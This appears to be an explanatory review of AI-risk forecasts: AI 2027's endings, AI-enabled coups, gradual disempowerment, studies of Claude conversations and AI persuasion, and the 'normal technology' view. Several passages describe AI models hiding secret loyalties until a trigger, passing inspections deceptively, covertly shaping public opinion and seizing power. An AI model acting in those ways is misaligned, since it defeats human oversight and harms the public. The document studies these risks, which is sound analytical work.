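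Outside experts help because they outnumber those OpenBrain had and have spent less time convincing one another that everything is fine. At the time of the vote, only about ten people inside the secret project have at least a year's experience with the relevant problem. If secrecy kept everyone else out, even a large company could have too few people to check its most important decision.

Since OpenBrain makes all three changes at once, the comparison can't show which one saves humanity. OpenBrain also acquires much more computing power in the slowdown ending. Without that, it might have had to choose between safety and staying ahead of DeepCent.

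### How much luck the good ending needs

The slowdown ending arguably depends on luck. The committee's vote would have gone the other way if two members had changed their minds. Someone also has to leak the memo while Agent-4 is still weak enough to catch. The researchers then take about two months to find a training method that works, in a field where experts have never agreed on what is safe. China's AI is both treacherous and weaker than America's, so it accepts a bargain when it might have helped start a war.

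The riskiest moment in the slowdown ending comes with Safer-4. AI systems have written most of the tests and most of the argument that it is safe, and the human researchers can no longer keep up. Some ask for more time, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind. The committee gave the same reason for continuing in the race ending, but this time the AI happens to be aligned.

Kokotajlo and colleagues largely agree with this criticism. In an appendix, they credit the outcome partly to luck and to "virtuous people winning power struggles", and say their technical assumptions are optimistic. They don't recommend either ending as a plan, though they think slowing down is the better choice at the vote. They instead recommend *AI 2040*, a plan published in 2026 in which people use expert-level AI for a decade before anyone builds superintelligence.

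AI 2027 also says that several leading AI companies seem to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending, or even for the race ending, but with an AI that happens to be aligned. If so, the companies are counting on luck that the scenario's authors wouldn't want to rely on.

### Who rules in the good ending

After the slowdown, the Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. The AI Safer-4 obeys the committee. Voters never chose the committee as a body, and most of them hardly know what it does.

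Some committee members fantasise about taking over the world. A few executives could secretly train the AI to obey them while it appeared to serve everybody. They hold back partly because they fear that their allies or the AI would betray them, and partly because the AI's readable reasoning would expose the plot. The committee also requires all members to approve any change to the AI's instructions, and lets each member read what the others ask it.

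The 2028 election is mostly fair because the committee's members support different candidates and give both parties the same help. But the committee releases a superhuman AI with secret instructions to improve the public's opinion of AI. By 2029 people have a superintelligent adviser on their phones that tries to answer honestly "except on certain topics". The government uses a superintelligent surveillance system, mainly against real crime.

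In the slowdown ending, most people are rich and healthy in 2029, but whether they are disempowered depends on a committee of some ten to twenty people. AI 2027 treats two outcomes as plausible: the committee might be divided and lose control to Congress, and eventually to the public, or its members might purge their opponents and rule indefinitely. It doesn't choose between these outcomes, but estimates that the members would know by 2030 who had won. The ending that avoids extinction could therefore still concentrate power in a few people, even though the AI does exactly what its owners intend.

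### How a few people could govern without everybody else

Kokotajlo and colleagues refer readers to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought. The report starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to produce things. Any of these groups can refuse. In established democracies, soldiers rarely attempt coups because they are loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

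A plot with many members is also hard to keep secret. Suppose each conspirator has a 1% chance of giving it away, independently of the others. The chance that it stays secret is then about 5% with 300 conspirators (0.99³⁰⁰) and 97% with three. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use unreleased models internally, describes a hypothetical small plot in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's newest system and begin to use it to gain power.

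Forethought describes three ways in which AI could replace the people whose help a coup normally needs. The simplest is to make AI openly loyal to a leader. For example, a head of state insists that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and during a crisis nobody has time to settle what the robots should do if an order is illegal. The robots wouldn't have to replace the whole army, since some past coups needed only a few battalions while other troops stayed out of the way. AI has also replaced the officials who would have resigned or leaked documents, and a general strike achieves little if machines keep the power stations running.

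An AI system's loyalty can also be secret. A chief executive whose research staff are all obedient AI systems could order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. That model would pass it on to its successors, and the army could end up using some of them. The government would inspect them, but that might be too late if earlier models had already learned to pass the inspection. Researchers have trained models that hide their true goals until a signal appears, though Forethought says that today's versions are crude and easy to discover.

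In the last route, which needs no AI in the army, a few people with far better AI than everyone else use it to design weapons, hack other people's robots or plan an ordinary seizure of power. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company might be able to run millions or even billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert. An executive could keep the best systems private, since companies already use new models for months before releasing them.

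All of this depends on AI far more capable than today's, and most of it also depends on robots that can replace soldiers. Armies might refuse to buy such robots from one supplier, and inspectors will have AI too. But the argument doesn't depend on AI being misaligned, so someone who expects alignment to be easy will find it harder to dismiss than the race ending.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI-enabled coups* adds that the two dangers reinforce each other. Someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust the AI with that power and can't easily use other people to control it. If the AI turned out to be misaligned, it could then take power for itself.

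Forethought recommends that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups and let independent experts search it for secret loyalties. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several companies and that no single person command enough of it to seize power. The committee's shared records fit this advice well, but merging six American AI projects into one does not. Forethought wants governments to avoid a single central project unless they need it to reduce some other risk. In *AI 2027*, the government does need the merger, because it makes the slowdown possible and so helps prevent an AI takeover. But the merger also makes it easier for a small group to seize power.

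### How the forecast has fared

Many readers took the title as a firm prediction. AI 2027 says in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to match people at nearly all intellectual work, but that its authors' median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. One author, Eli Lifland, had a median of 2030 for an AI that can do all of a top company's coding. In July 2025 the group pushed its forecast a year and a half later, but still considered 2027 a serious possibility.

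In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, AI takes over coding in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would take 35 months and happen in early 2028, and at 75% it would happen in late 2027. Such a delay hardly affects the scenario's logic, although it gives governments more time to prepare.

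The group revised its timelines again in April and August 2026. It subtitled the April revision with a reminder that it had promised to update "in both directions", which suggests that some dates had moved closer again. The August revision added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their work.

The main criticism of the original timeline model is that it assumes the trend will accelerate. AI 2027 forecast that AI would manage tasks of several years by March 2027, on METR's measure of task length. By February 2026 the figure was about twelve hours. Reaching even one working year of 2,000 hours would take another 7.4 doublings. At one doubling every four months, the rate AI 2027 gives for the period since 2024, that would take until the middle of 2028. Reaching it by March 2027 would require a doubling every seven or eight weeks. The forecast also requires an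 80% success rate, whereas the twelve-hour figure is for a 50% success rate.

The physicist who blogs as titotal objected in 2025 that the model's accelerating curve had little evidence behind it. Suppose that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total can then never exceed

4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months,

after which the model has AI completing tasks of unlimited length, almost regardless of what it can do today. Titotal also noticed that a graph the authors had published didn't come from their model.

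AI 2027 corrected the graph, and the July 2025 delay followed the criticism. It still predicts acceleration, because AI that does AI research should speed up the trend. An AI that could do any job would also have no limit on the length of its tasks, so the curve would have to bend upwards at some point. Neither argument gives a date for the bend. People who expect AI to spread slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, can accept the whole trend and still doubt that governments would give AI control of their armies within a year of getting a good AI adviser.

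## Gradual disempowerment: losing influence while living standards rise

In *AI 2027*, people lose control within months of a single vote. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., first released in January 2025 and later at ICML, a leading machine learning conference) describes how the same loss could happen over decades without any seizure of power, which can still worry someone who finds *AI 2027* too fast to believe.

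The argument has six steps:

1. People live under large systems, such as economies and states, which give them much of what they want.
2. They do so for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, the second reason disappears and the first gets weaker.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will supply it more efficiently.
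5. A loss of influence over one system makes it harder to correct the others.
6. If the losses add up, people become disempowered, and may in the end be unable to feed or protect themselves.

The second step is the hardest to test. Every society so far has needed its people, so nobody knows how much of their good treatment comes from being needed and how much from votes, laws and ordinary decency. Pensioners offer a partial test. They no longer work, yet governments in rich democracies are very reluctant to cut their pensions, which suggests that votes give some protection even to people whose work isn't needed. But those governments still depend on the pensioners' children, who also vote and expect to retire one day.

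### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for work has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. The two are connected. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee because they want wages, and their customers can buy it because someone pays for their work. If AI does most of the work, workers receive less of the money, and businesses have less reason to produce what workers like to buy. Strikes and boycotts also lose force, because a company with AI staff can ignore a strike and people with less income have less spending to withhold.

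Competition would push firms to replace workers with AI even if their managers disliked it. An AI worker doesn't need years of training, and a company can copy it as often as it likes. Payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules apply to human workers but not to software. Students also stop preparing for jobs they expect AI to take, and the resulting shortage of trained people gives employers another reason to use AI.

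Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, and simple arithmetic shows how one could become the other. Suppose a family's investments grow by 10% a year while the whole economy, driven by AI firms that trade mainly with one another, grows by 30%. After 20 years the family is almost seven times as rich, but its share of the economy is only

(1.1 / 1.3)²⁰ ≈ 3.5%

of what it was. That is relative disempowerment, and it may be very comfortable. The trouble comes with things that nobody can make more of. If the price of land rises as fast as the economy, the family can afford less than a twentieth as much land as before. Energy and raw materials could go the same way if AI firms outbid everyone for them. Entertainment might be almost free while people struggled to pay for somewhere to live.

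### Culture

Culture here means beliefs and habits as well as art and news. Kulveit and colleagues say ideas spread or die out somewhat like species. Some spread because they help the people who hold them, and others because they exploit a weakness. Until now, the harm an idea could do has been limited, because an ideology that ruined its followers eventually lost them. AI systems can write, recommend and pass on ideas without any human believers, so that limit might no longer apply.

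Their example is Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, another company's model, can adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small. People also did much to spread Sydney because they found it funny or alarming, so the case doesn't show an idea surviving without them.

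A culture can flourish and still lose its influence. Many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and larger audiences than their grandparents had, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. Human culture as a whole might end up in a similar position.

The argument about culture is the hardest to make precise, because culture shapes what people want. People who had grown up with AI companions and AI-written stories might sincerely prefer them. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this problem but don't offer a way to distinguish a culture that has stopped serving people from one that has only changed their tastes.

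### A government that lives on AI revenue

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that the need for skilled workers and willing soldiers encouraged rulers to build schools and extend the vote. A government also has to avoid enraging the families of its police. If AI took over the taxable work and much of the policing, both pressures would weaken.

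The table gives an invented example of a country whose economy triples while wages halve. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20% throughout.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Profits, later mostly from AI firms | 40 | 270 |
| Revenue from wages | 18 | 9 |
| Revenue from profits | 8 | 54 |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 69% | 14% |
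| Revenue lost if bad government halves wages | 35% | 7% |

Before AI, a government that neglected its schools or drove its best workers abroad would soon run short of money. After AI, doing either would barely reduce its revenue. If the government paid out 30 of its 63 units of revenue to the public, workers' total income after tax would rise from 42 to 51, and the government would still have more left for everything else than it had before AI. People would be about a fifth better off, but nearly 60% of their income would come from a government that no longer needed them. The citizens' dividend in *AI 2040* would therefore have to be hard for a government to stop paying.

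States that live on oil are an example of how this can happen. Political scientists call them rentier states because their income is more like rent than a tax on their citizens' work. People who pay little tax have less reason to get involved in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A state funded by AI would have the same sort of income and could spend it the same way.

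The comparison with oil states understates the problem in one respect. An oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and guard the palace, whereas an AI state could replace many of them. The two also differ in their sources of revenue, though this makes neither clearly worse. AI companies, unlike oil deposits, can lobby, withhold their services and perhaps move their data centres abroad. A government that depended on three or four such companies for revenue might end up obeying them, and influence would then pass to the companies' owners, as in a concentration of power.

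Norway also complicates the comparison, because it was already an established democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one. A windfall needn't ruin good institutions that already exist. But Norway puts most of its oil money into a public fund and still taxes wages heavily, and its government needs a healthy, educated workforce much as its neighbours' governments do. It is therefore poor evidence about what would happen in a country that could manage without its workers.

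### How one loss weakens the next correction

Voters can ask the state to step in when markets harm people, and newspapers and public opinion can restrain the state when it behaves badly. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these links between markets, the state and public opinion can also spread harm from one to another. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence both the law and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies have similar reasons to oppose regulation and could become much richer than tobacco companies ever were.

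A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. If the state makes up for lost wages, people come to depend on it. If it protects them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read. Citizens could demand more referendums to keep that power in check, but this would expose the state more to any effect AI had already had on public opinion. A country that refuses to replace its workers and soldiers with AI may fall behind countries that do.

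In the tobacco example, many governments did eventually tax cigarettes heavily and ban smoking in public places, and far fewer people now smoke. This took decades and depended on scientists, voters and officials whom the companies couldn't replace. Whether people could do the same with AI would depend on how many of those roles they still held when they agreed that something was wrong.

### Why better lives may speed it up

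All of this could happen without medicine getting worse or incomes falling. An AI-run state might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Amodei's medical forecast could come true in full, and the AI finance ministers he describes could make good decisions, while people had less and less say in medicine or economic policy.

Good results may speed up the process, because delegating usually helps the person who does it. The Kenyan clinical officers who used AI Consult seldom followed its most serious warnings in full. If a later version clearly saved lives, a responsible manager would tell the officers to follow it. After some years the clinic might hire people with less training. Patients would have gained at every step, but the staff would be less able to notice when the program was wrong.

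When someone hands a task to AI, any resulting loss of human influence falls mostly on other people. Suppose that handing over the task is worth $500 to that person, but weakens human influence by an amount worth a hundredth of a cent to each of 10 million citizens. The total cost is $1,000, twice the benefit, but the person deciding bears almost none of it. He would lose by refusing on his own, but if everyone hands over such tasks, everyone ends up worse off. Pollution creates a similar problem, but people can measure smoke, whereas nobody knows how to put a figure on a small loss of collective influence, and it might be zero.

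### What people hand over in conversations with Claude

The largest study of disempowerment in actual AI use is about individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Under one definition, a person is disempowered in a situation if their beliefs about it are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, if a man is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, Claude might convince him that the forest is scrubland, press him into putting jobs above nature, or draft a public comment for him that misstates his view. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate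 by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered.

AI models read the conversations instead of people, to protect privacy. One model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a check, over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values.

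A severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer. In typical cases, Claude assured users that they were the victims of a conspiracy, or wrote their messages to a partner word for word. Signs of actual harm were also rare. Users had adopted and acted on false beliefs in about 0.048% of conversations, and had taken actions that didn't fit their values in 0.018%. Some of the second group regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". These two figures are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly. At the 0.076% rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential for false beliefs.

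Users' ratings of these conversations are more worrying than how often the conversations occur. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did those in which people seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Only conversations in which people had acted against their values, and often regretted it, got a lower share than average. A company that trained its AI simply to please users would therefore tend to make the problem worse. The potential for disempowerment also rose in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, though perhaps only because different people were leaving ratings or because users had become more open about their troubles.

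Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a different problem, society's permanent loss of influence over its institutions. Sharma and colleagues say this could happen with or without the kind of harm they measured. For example, a programmer can hand over a whole job to AI and keep their beliefs and values intact. Software made up about 40% of the conversations and had among the lowest rates of disempowerment, under 1% even when moderate cases are counted, compared with about 8% for relationships and lifestyle. Yet AI has probably taken over more human work in software than in almost any other field.

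### Whether AI can out-argue people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. Several of the researchers are at the UK AI Security Institute. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table compares the changes in ratings with those after a non-political chat.

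| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of the debaters came back after practising against the AI that had beaten them, and they still lost by 4.1 points.

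The AI seems to have won by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and no longer outperformed the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

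In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by about 7p per person, while the AI increased them by 21p.

Most of the effect had worn off by September 2026, when the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's advantage in fundraising had also disappeared when people made a new decision about four and a half months later. A shift of about two points on an agreement scale is also not equivalent to a shift of two per cent of the vote. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but the experiments didn't test that.

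The study is good evidence for one step in the argument about culture. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a charity or party that could get better results from software would be tempted to stop hiring them for text campaigns. The study is weak evidence that AI can reshape what a society believes, because the participants were paid volunteers, the conversations lasted about 14 minutes, and a person had always told the AI what to argue. Those human instructions make the study more directly relevant to concentration of power. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies supplying such systems could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will defend. They also suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with rich ones.

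### Would aligned AI prevent it?

If AI systems did what people wanted, they might notice this danger and warn everyone. They could also act as representatives, reading every bill and negotiating for citizens who don't have time. Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates among the remedies worth developing.

They doubt that alignment would be enough, because a company's AI would still cut costs and a ministry's AI would still improve efficiency, but neither would be responsible for preserving people's influence. A warning doesn't solve the problem of the man with the $500 task either, since he may believe it and still lose by acting alone. AI would help more by making it easier for people to agree on common rules and check that others follow them. For that, citizens would need AI about as good as the AI that firms and ministries use, which alignment alone doesn't ensure.

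### Would owners stay in charge?

Another objection is that machines own no property, and the shareholders who own companies can dismiss an AI manager that ignores them. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Millidge on England's landed aristocracy, which held most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. This shows that an early lead in property may not last through rapid growth. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so their example is weak evidence about whether owners would lose power to their own machines.

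Owners can also keep legal title to a company while giving up decisions about how it is run. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company that people would own and AI systems would run. The owner would give an AI manager a digital certificate, and the manager could then sign contracts, spend the company's money and pass some of its powers to other AI systems. The proposal is meant to make somebody answerable when AI causes harm, but the owner might have very little to do. An owner who had stopped following the business would find it hard to know when to intervene.

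Even if owners did keep control, most people own too little for this to protect them. If the objection is right, a rich minority would be in charge instead of nobody.

### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that the scenario leaves out politics. In it, each loss of influence only leads to further losses, as if the public would do nothing in response. But people have resisted new machines before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of those whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the weavers were. Countries would also respond differently, with Europe perhaps cushioning job losses and China controlling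 the technology more tightly, so people seem unlikely to lose influence in the same way everywhere.

Fear of AI could change how AI develops before the most powerful systems exist. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a break in society that people cause by acting on what they expect AI to become. It might stop the technology, end in violent conflict, or fail. Jedlička accepts that some paths could still lead to disempowerment.

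This criticism is fair in that the scenario covers pressure in much more detail than resistance. It is less fair if it implies that Kulveit and colleagues think nothing can be done, since they propose limits on AI's autonomy, taxes on its revenues and stronger democratic procedures. The loom-breakers are also not an encouraging precedent, because they lost. In an illustrative graph in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse only later. If that is right, people would have the least reason to strike in the early years, when strikes could be most effective.

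A toy model makes the disagreement more precise. Let h be the share of important decisions that people can still influence. Each year delegation removes a fraction d of it, and people win some back at a rate r, which requires both influence to use and lost ground to recover. The yearly change in h is then

r × h × (1 − h) − d × h.

If r is 10% and d is 5%, influence settles at 1 − d/r, or one half. If r is 4% and d is still 5%, influence falls towards zero. Kulveit and colleagues in effect expect d to exceed r, while Jedlička expects r to exceed d at least in some countries and at some times. Neither gives a way to estimate the two rates.

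*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo (2026) attempts a mathematical model in which governments focus on visible crises, lose the experts who could plan ahead, and then can't rebuild that expertise. In the simulation, the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with common safeguards. These estimates depend on how strong Sahoo assumes each effect is, so they aren't evidence about real governments.

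Measuring human influence would help more than running another simulation. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, the share of popular culture that people still create, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. They also want to know how to distinguish AI that helps people do their jobs from AI that displaces them, and when the loss of influence would become irreversible. The only long data series they give, labour's share of American income, had barely changed when they wrote.

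## AI as a normal technology: slow spread and neither extreme

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University explain why they expect neither Amodei's century of medical progress in a decade nor the takeover in *AI 2027*. They forecast what they consider the median outcome, and they want people to treat AI as a tool and stay in control of it.

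*AI as Normal Technology* counts even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal". In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a 2026 keynote at the ICML conference, Narayanan, one of its authors, put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. He expects AI to take decades, as that revolution did.

### Forty years to rebuild a factory

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path of a technology into stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns the methods into products. A person or firm then adopts a product, and diffusion is the spread of adoption to more people and firms. Diffusion can be very slow because it may require firms to reorganise and customs and laws to change.

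Electric power is their main example. Factories used to have one huge steam engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first tried replacing the steam engine with an electric generator, which didn't work well. The benefits came when they realised they could send electricity wherever they needed it, and arranged the whole factory around an assembly line. They also had to change how they trained and hired workers. Narayanan says this took 40 years.

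He thinks software is near the start of a similar change. Models have improved quickly and programmers are learning to use them, but writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work before AI. The rest is finding out what customers need, then testing, installing and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, a team would be only 1.5 times as fast. Larger gains might come from reorganising the industry, for example if companies wrote their own programs instead of buying them.

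The need for real-world experience may also slow the development of better AI. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to learn from real failures, which takes time and may require testing that people don't want to be part of. According to *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, each advance would therefore have to wait until the previous one was in wide use. The commentary also gives the objection that an AI with superhuman coding ability might have general skills that carry over to other work. The speed limit is plausible for driving or nursing, but much less so for mathematics and some AI research, where a computer can check the result without waiting for people to use the system.

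### What slow adoption would delay

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, medical gains and a sudden loss of control are both less likely in the next few years. A new drug has to pass trials, and then hospitals have to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous, which would include the armies that governments hand over to AI in *AI 2027*. Some dangers, however, could arise even if very few people or organizations adopted AI.

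| Event | Who has to adopt AI first | Does slow adoption delay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Patients get new medicines | Drug companies, regulators and hospitals | Yes |
| AI commands armies | Governments and armed forces | Yes |
| Gradual disempowerment | Most firms and ministries | Yes |
| Intelligence explosion | One AI company | Very little |
| Cyberattack or engineered epidemic | The attackers | No, and defenders may be worse prepared |

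Scientific research is also an exception. *Could AI slow science?*, a 2025 article in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, reports that the number of papers using AI quadrupled across 20 fields between 2012 and 2022. A company that sells a faulty AI product may lose customers, but scientists get credit for publishing long before anyone knows whether the work was useful. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore fear that AI will produce many more papers without adding much knowledge. In medicine, researchers could then have more false leads to test with the same number of trials.

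### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor split "intelligence" into capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They find the word too vague to support the argument, common in takeover stories, that a system could become so intelligent that nobody could stop it. Capability is roughly how well a system can do things, and power is how much it can change in the world. A brilliant system with no money, network access or authority over anyone has a lot of capability but little power. Because people can decide how much power to give a system, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI development will reach a point after which people can't stay in control.

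In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor propose limiting AI's power by ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it behaves abnormally. They also recommend least privilege, the rule that a program should get only the access its task requires. Under that rule, Amodei's virtual biologist could design an experiment on a virus, but a person would have to approve the order for the DNA. Narayanan expects more and more office work to become supervision of this kind, and compares it to operating a crane, which does the lifting while a person controls it.

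Narayanan also thinks superhuman AI would have less of an advantage than people assume. No intelligence could forecast the exact weather a year ahead, and he believes people are already close to the limit of what is possible on a surprising number of tasks. On most other tasks, he says, people lack learning and tools more than intelligence. Since AI is one of those tools, the contest would be between AI acting alone and people using AI.

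The view of AI as a normal technology is too optimistic about some tasks. Humans don't seem to be near the limit of persuasion, since AI moved opinions more than champion debaters did. People using AI also stay ahead only while they can tell its good advice from its bad advice, and mathematicians already struggle to check OpenAI's manuscripts.

The bigger problem is that capability can produce power. An AI that is good enough at hacking can get network access without anyone granting it, and Agent-5 in *AI 2027* gains authority just by giving good advice. Least privilege, which limits a system to the access its task requires, helps against hacking if the defences hold, but it doesn't stop officials from freely choosing to give an AI more authority.

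Narayanan responds that society should refuse to let AI own companies and hire and fire people, because the result would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy even if the AI were aligned. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms into handing over control anyway. Narayanan accepts that preventing this will take hard political work and isn't guaranteed to succeed.

### Resilience or restriction

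Kapoor and Narayanan concede that criminals don't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they compare two defences. Nonproliferation means trying to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands, for example by licensing models or restricting open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Resilience means making society better at withstanding and recovering from attacks, whoever carries them out.

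Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience mainly because they expect nonproliferation to fail. A nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are well known. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To maintain that gap, governments would need lasting control over what companies and researchers may publish. The American government once tried to restrict encryption software in a similar way, and even opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some, but encryption later became the basis of online banking.

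Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. Fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs until something breaks, have for years found flaws on a scale no person could match. Attackers and defenders could both download them for free, but defenders knew their own systems better and could fix the flaws. To guard against biological attacks, they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps.

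In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson discusses whether AI is a normal technology. Kapoor and Narayanan report that he agrees with them about its slow effect on jobs. But he thinks its risks are abnormal, because dangerous abilities can emerge that even the developers didn't expect. In his view, this justifies stopping companies from releasing some products.

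Thompson's worry is stronger for biology than for software. A company can send a patch to millions of computers overnight, but even the COVID vaccines took months. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the American government has done little about it. If public models catch up within months while a hospital needs years to replace its computers, resilience will come too late. A few months' delay would then help, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might be useful in the short run.

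### Fast models and slow firms in 2026

In 2026 there was a wide gap between what AI could do and what firms did with it, which is consistent with the essay's argument. In two years, the length of software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate rose from minutes to about twelve hours. Over the eight months to July 2026, the share of American firms using AI rose only from 18% to 22%, according to US Census figures.

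New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of adoption grow by a constant percentage each year. For AI, the odds are p / (1 − p), where p is the share of firms using it. They rose from 0.22 to 0.28 in those eight months, or about 46% a year. At that rate, half of firms would use AI by late 2029 and 90% by 2035. But two surveys are too few to establish a curve, and using AI for something is much easier than reorganising a firm around it.

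McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) finds that 40% of companies with over $1 billion in revenue are scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. This flat share supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow spread, but less than it seems to, because firms that compete on price may pass their savings on to customers, and those savings would not show up in earnings.

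AI's unreliability may explain part of the gap. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Suppose an agent processes 70% of a firm's invoices correctly. The firm can leave those to the agent if they are always the same 70%, but if the agent fails at random, someone has to check every invoice. Narayanan says none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between the two cases.

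Other evidence points to faster change. AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years, so individuals, at least, don't need forty years to adopt it. AI companies also use their own models first, so slow adoption elsewhere hardly delays AI research. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $917. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues objected that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. They still counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

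### Where they disagree with the AI 2027 team

Narayanan now says that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that it would automatically lead to superintelligence or mass unemployment. A self-improving system might only try thousands of small changes and keep those that worked. Replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers would be much harder, because AI is best where a computer can check the answer and nobody has a clear test for creativity.

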